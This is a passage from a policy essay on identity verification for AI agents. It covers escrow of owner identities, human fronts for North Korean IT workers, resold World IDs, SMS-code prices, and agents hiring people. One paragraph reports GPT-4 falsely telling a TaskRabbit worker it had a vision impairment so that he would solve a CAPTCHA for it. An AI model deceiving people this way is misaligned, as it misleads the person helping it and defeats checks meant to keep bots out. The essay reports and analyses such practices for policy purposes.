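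The separation is probably weaker than the paper suggests. The paper treats the legal authority as a third party that has to approach both bodies, yet it also lists law enforcement among the authorities that may trace an owner. The police ministry holds the names, so its own investigators need only the SIC's half from outside, and Chinese police can generally demand evidence from an organisation without a judge's approval.

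Cryptography could make the separation stricter. In a threshold scheme, several parties hold shares of a key, and nobody can use the key until enough of them cooperate. Suppose the key is 7, the starting value of the line 7 + 3*x*. A court holds the line's value at *x* = 1 (10), and an ombudsman holds its value at *x* = 2 (13). Either value alone fits every possible key. With both values, they can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step and so starts at 7. If such a key encrypted the link between Ana and her agent, the police could copy every database and still need both the court and the ombudsman to decrypt it.

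He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better. They chose the simpler design because the ministry's service already worked that way, and they argue that the state would appoint the holders of the shares anyway. That is a fair point about China, but the choice of design would matter more in a country where a court or an ombudsman can refuse the police.

The SIC can also cut off all of a person's agents without learning her name, so a journalist who relied on agents could lose them all on the same day. Its procedures allow this only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, but the paper does not settle which agencies qualify or how the person could appeal.

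### When escrow is compatible with anonymity

He and colleagues propose three conditions for using escrow. The agent's actions must have legal consequences, companies must threaten people's privacy more than the state does, and courts must credibly restrain the authority that can uncover names. Where the last condition fails, they advise, "do not deploy escrow here." They decline to say whether China meets it, saying this requires legal analysis outside their expertise.

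The available evidence suggests it does not. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of China's Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. Chinese courts have jailed people for criticising the government online. The system would give people more privacy from retailers, but those who criticise officials could not safely rely on it.

Their first condition also covers less than the system does. They argue that no major jurisdiction allows large-scale untraceable financial or contractual activity. This is a reasonable case for tracing agents that buy and sell, but it hardly applies to agents that post opinions or read the news. The design would still let a forum demand the same proof as a bank. If a forum did so, the South Korean court's objection would apply, because everyone would have to identify themselves in advance so that the authorities could find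 a few offenders.

Where courts are independent, escrow could be acceptable for errands such as Ana's booking. A judge would have to approve each disclosure on evidence against that particular agent, and Ana would have to learn of it in time to object, as an anonymous speaker can under the American tests. He and colleagues themselves recommend an independent overseer, published figures on tracing, and legal powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them. Even with these safeguards, if Ana worked for a government department, she would have good reason not to use a registered agent to tell a newspaper about falsified safety records.

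## People who lend their identity to software

An operator who must show that a real person is behind an agent can pay someone to be that person. A human front is someone who lends a name, account, credential or presence so that an agent, or an operator who wants to stay hidden, passes as that person. Identity laundering means using human fronts to make automated or concealed activity look like that of ordinary verified people. It can defeat even an identity check that works perfectly, because the front is a real person with genuine papers but isn't the one acting.

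Fronts can lend several things:

- a verified account or credential, such as a World ID
- a name and address, which an employer can put on a contract and a parcel
- a physical presence, for example at an interview or a fingerprint scan
- approval of what an AI has written, which makes it look like a person's own work

Most of the court cases concern names and addresses used to hide a foreign worker, not an AI agent. But the employers saw little more than code, messages and an American name, and an AI agent could have supplied the code and messages.

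### Americans who stood in for North Koreans

North Korea has thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs abroad under other people's names. The government confiscates most of their salaries, according to Fortune, and the workers use AI to fabricate work and hide their faces. Estimates of the proceeds are hard to reconcile. The US Treasury estimates nearly $800 million for 2024 alone, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, while the FBI estimates hundreds of millions to $1 billion over five years, according to Fortune.

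Minh Vong, a Maryland man, lent his own identity to a man in China who was probably North Korean. In March 2023, Vong interviewed online with the chief executive of a Virginia company and showed his driving licence and US passport, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. His résumé falsely listed a degree and 16 years of experience, but the documents correctly established his identity and the American citizenship the job required. The company assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration without knowing that the man in China was writing the software.

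Three other men lent their names and helped the workers pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting (the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*). Two of them, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis, then a soldier, took drug tests for the workers, the Justice Department said when they pleaded guilty. The third, Audricus Phagnasay, received at least $3,450, and the judge ordered him to forfeit the $681,926 that the workers had earned in his name. He and Salazar got probation, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

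Other cases relied on stolen identities. Christina Chapman of Arizona kept company laptops at home for IT workers, with notes on which identity went with which machine. Much of the income appeared in tax records under the names of people whose identities the workers had stolen or borrowed (the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, 2025). Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang set up companies with no staff or business of their own to make the workers seem to be employed by American firms (the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*). Erick Prince's company supplied employers with IT workers it described as "certified", and Matthew Knoot hosted laptops addressed to a man whose identity the conspirators had stolen (the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for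 Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*). Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold Americans' identities to the workers (the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*).

| Convicted | Identities used | US companies | Proceeds | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 68 stolen | 309 | More than $17 million | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | At least 80 stolen | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
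| Vong | His own | At least 13 | More than $970,000 | 15 months |
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | Their own | At least 10 | About $1.28 million | 12 months for Travis, probation for the others |
| Knoot and Prince, in separate cases | False and stolen | Nearly 70 | More than $1.2 million | 18 months each |
| Didenko | Stolen | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |

A video check can catch an impostor, as a case from October 2026 shows. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) describes how John Kurrle, a defence contractor with a top secret clearance, pleaded guilty to letting others apply for jobs in his name. They made at least 88 applications and got nine offers, including one to work on generative AI for the US military. On a video call, the company that made that offer noticed that the man on screen was not Kurrle's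 age and did not look like him, and it dismissed him before he did any work on the military contract. If Kurrle had taken the call himself, as Vong did, the company would have seen the right man. The longest job lasted about three weeks, and the two jobs with published pay brought in roughly $7,000. Kurrle says he didn't know at the time that North Korea was involved.

Employers' better checks seem to be increasing the demand for people like Vong. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that on October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against 14 people over a scheme that had drawn about $3 million from 70 employers. In a separate operation that September, the FBI had gone to more than 40 homes in Texas. The Justice Department (2026) said that the North Korean workers were increasingly recruiting Americans to get around companies'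 improved detection. According to an FBI notice published the same day, they now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings, give fingerprints and hand over their social media accounts, among other things. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI has seen the workers discuss where to find Americans "facing financial stress".

### World IDs for sale

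Each person is supposed to have only one World ID, but the holder can sell it. In 2023, people in China could not register for one, and some bought registrations from people in Cambodia and Africa for $30 or less, according to a social media post in ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market*. The cryptocurrency reward for signing up was worth $20 according to the post, so the buyers presumably expected later payments or a rise in the currency's price.

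The evidence for this trade includes few numbers. The Conversation presents it only as an allegation that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and sell. The company did not deny that a market existed. It said the main concern was verified World IDs sold through outside apps, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. Alex Blania, one of its founders, acknowledged that people could buy logins but said buyers could not claim tokens without another iris scan or a face match (Biometric Update). That protected the company's tokens, but a forum that accepted the login as proof of a distinct human would still have let the buyer in.

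The seller may lose more than the buyer gains. If World enforces its limit, someone who sold her only World ID for $30 can't simply enrol again, and would have no ID to use if websites later began asking for one. The current version lets users recover their accounts, so she might be able to take the ID back. Buyers would then pay less for an ID they could lose, and might prefer to rent one from a person who stays in touch.

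Official identity checks have the same weakness. The security firm DomainTools found a Chinese-language shop selling TikTok accounts in bulk, some advertised as already real-name verified (DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*). The advertisement suggests that customers will pay for accounts that have passed China's check, though it doesn't prove that these had.

### The price of 10,000 accounts

Most websites use a much weaker check than an iris scan: they text a code to a new user's phone. Businesses with racks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. Buyers usually don't need a person to lend their identity, because the code proves only that somebody controls a phone number. The prices these businesses charge therefore give a baseline for measuring how much more it would cost to get past a stronger check.

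The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025, tracks these prices every day for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers identified 17 sellers and selected the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate the index from four of these at a time and keep the others in reserve. The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

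| Country | Average price per code | Platform | Average price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

At the American price, codes for 10,000 accounts cost $2,600 if every code works. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A buyer who had to pay for failed codes too would spend about $12,400 with the less reliable seller.

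Suppose the site instead requires a credential limited to one per person, and people will rent theirs out for $10 a month. This price is hypothetical, since nobody appears to have published a reliable figure. An operator who wants 10,000 accounts would have to rent credentials from 10,000 people, for $100,000 a month. He would also have to find and manage those people, and risk one of them exposing him.

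A small operation could easily afford to rent identities. The Zurich researchers used 34 accounts on Reddit, and renting 34 people's identities would cost $340 a month. If ten sites accepted the same credential, an operator could rent 1,000 identities for $10,000 a month and open 10,000 accounts. Limiting each person to one account per site therefore works well against huge numbers of fake followers but poorly against a few dozen persuasive accounts.

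NATO StratCom COE, a research centre, tests the market for fake engagement by buying it. In its latest experiment, it received more than 100,000 fake likes, comments and similar items from over 30,000 accounts. Platforms removed just over half of the accounts it identified, the highest rate it has recorded.

The Cambridge team thinks that regulating SIM cards would discourage manipulation, and attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Photo ID rules also prevent honest users from having a phone number that isn't tied to their name. The market has honest customers too, such as people getting round censorship, as Malaysiakini (2025) notes. Britain's law against SIM farms does less harm to anonymity because it targets people running racks of cards and doesn't require every phone buyer to show a passport. Russia banned registering accounts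 for other people, and sellers had suspended codes for Russian numbers by September 2025, but sellers in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

### Agents that hire people

In 2023, before GPT-4's release, researchers tested whether the model could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. He then gave it the answer, without knowing that he was standing in for software. The researchers helped the model, so the test did not show that it could have arranged all this alone.

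AI agents can use RentAHuman without hiding that they are agents. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the site on February 1, 2026, to let agents hire people for physical tasks such as making deliveries, taking photos and attending events. It pays workers in cryptocurrency, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. More than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the site's count (JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026)).

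The number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how much work there is. In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), an Ars Technica reporter describes earning nothing. The company's own profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

A person hired by an AI agent becomes a front when somebody treats her presence as evidence of who is acting. A woman who photographs a shop window for an agent isn't laundering an identity, because she isn't pretending to be anyone and the shop has no reason to care who wanted the picture. But if the agent sends her to view a flat as the future tenant, the landlord judges the wrong person. If it pays her to hold her face in front of a camera so that an account passes an identity check, the website's operator makes the same mistake. No public case appears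 to show an agent hiring someone through RentAHuman to pass an identity check, but the service makes the hiring easy, and the worker may never learn who the agent is acting for.

Disclosure rules handle such cases poorly. The EU requires that people be told when they deal directly with an AI system, but a landlord who talks to the hired woman is dealing with a human. She knows that an agent sent her, but the landlord, who has more need to know, does not.

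### A signature on the software's work

The easiest way to lend an identity to software is to approve its output under one's own name. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Neither lawyer had meant to disguise an AI as a lawyer, but LoDuca's signature had that effect because the court relied on a qualified person to vouch for the text.

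An operator could do this deliberately by paying someone to approve posts. At $15 an hour and 400 posts an hour, approval adds less than four cents to the cost of each post. That pace would probably fail the European Commission's test of proper review. But the reviewer's name and clicks are genuine, so nobody can expose the arrangement without review records, and records of that kind could also identify an honest volunteer.

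### People posing as agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, though people could watch. Within days, some of the agents' posts had convinced readers that machines were forming their own society.

The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or "just a human with a script" (Fortune (2026)). Gal Nagli of Wiz also got access to credentials that would have let him post as any agent on the site, according to another Fortune (2026) article. Gizmodo reports that somebody published a tool that let people post without an agent. A researcher at the security company Tenable joined the site posing as a bot and had trouble telling real bots from fake ones and from "humans in bot clothing (like me)".

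*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to distinguish human-directed accounts from autonomous ones by how regularly they posted, since software on a timer keeps steadier intervals than a person does. After a security breach on January 31, Moltbook went offline and reset the accounts' access. This affected the two groups differently, which supports the method. The famous posts about AI consciousness came from accounts with clear signs of human involvement. Among the accounts that seemed to run on their own, nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and the accounts almost never reciprocated each other's interactions.

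Human involvement can mean typing a post or telling an agent what to write, and timing alone can't always distinguish the two. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which suggests heavy automation. It did not establish that every account was non-human. Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

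People can also falsely label their own writing as machine-made. Someone who wants to spread a rumour or abuse a rival can post as a bot and blame the software. California's bot law and the EU's Article 50(1) address machines that people may mistake for humans, but neither appears to forbid a human from posing as a machine. A cryptographic signature would not show who composed the text, only who holds the key. Even if an AI company signed everything its model produced, a person could get their own sentence signed by telling the model to repeat it word for word.

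Posing as a bot might appeal to a whistleblower, since it gives readers no reason to look for a human author. Moltbook was a poor place to try it because its open database exposed the email addresses of agents' owners and thousands of private messages.

### What would stop a willing front

Prosecutors can already punish people who lend their identities for fraud, and a front who used her own name is usually the easiest person in the scheme to find. The threat of losing 200 times what she earned should deter some people, but it has not ended the trade. Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth laptop hosts American courts had sentenced in five months, and the FBI still had more than 40 suspected homes to visit in Texas that September. Prosecution also does little about a villager abroad who sold a World ID for $30 and may not have understood what she was selling.

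Holding people liable for lending their identity would barely affect honest anonymous users if prosecutors had to prove that the lender knowingly helped to deceive someone for gain or to cause harm. A ban on all lending would hurt those users badly unless legislators made exceptions. They would have to permit what the screenwriter Ian McLellan Hunter did when he took the credit for the story of *Roman Holiday* (1953), which Dalton Trumbo had written while Hollywood refused to employ him because of his politics. They would also have to let a woman hiding from a violent partner ask her sister to post a question for her.

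Limiting accounts per credential means an operator needs more fronts, but it does not detect any of them. Vong worked for at least 13 companies, and a rule of one account per person at each company would have admitted him to all of them. If each employer saw a different tag for him, as they would with a well-designed credential, none could have discovered the others. A cap across all employers would have exposed him, but only by linking everyone's activity across employers. Allowing each person three accounts on a site would help honest users who need a second one, but it would also let each front supply three.

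Repeated liveness checks, which ask a user to prove again that she is present, work better against sold credentials than against rented ones, because a buyer in another country can't show the seller's face at a later check. Matt Moynahan, the head of the security firm GetReal Security, has criticised World ID as a "point-in-time verification system" (Biometric Update). A recent upgrade is meant to confirm that the same person is present across sessions, according to Value the Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents*. But someone who rents out her credential can keep showing up for the checks. If she charges 25 cents for a daily check, each account costs the operator another $7.50 a month, which adds up to $75,000 for 10,000 accounts and $255 for 34.

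Those checks would also burden honest users. Each one creates a record of when a person was at her device, and people who share a computer, have no camera or can't hold still for one may lose access. Comparing faces only on the user's own phone, as World's Face Auth does, exposes less, but the website then has to rely on a device controlled by someone who may be lending out their identity. The checks are easiest to justify for jobs with access to sensitive systems, where the employer already knows the worker's name.

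Company law has dealt with fronts for much longer. Many countries require companies to tell a register who ultimately owns or controls them (their "beneficial owners"), often anyone with more than 25%. A similar rule for agents would make the person named on an account declare who directs the agent and who pays. This is principal disclosure to a register, and of these remedies it would be the hardest on someone like Ana. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that opening ownership registers to the general public interfered too seriously with owners' privacy, and those registers cover only people who chose to have a stake in a company.

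Such a rule would not reliably reveal the hidden party either. The Wangs' shell companies could truthfully have named the Wangs as their owners, since the North Koreans needed the companies' bank accounts and not their shares. A front who is willing to lie to an employer would probably lie on a disclosure form too. Prosecutors could charge the false declaration as another offence, but only after they had discovered the scheme by other means.

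The idea is more useful if it applies only to organisations that pay for accounts or agents in large numbers to sell things or win votes. American courts already accept that the public may learn who pays for political advertising. A company or campaign would have to declare what it spends on agents and on the people who lend those agents their identities. A satirist with one unpaid account would not have to file a declaration. Auditors could check each declaration against bank records, so an operator who paid 10,000 people $10 each would have to explain those payments.
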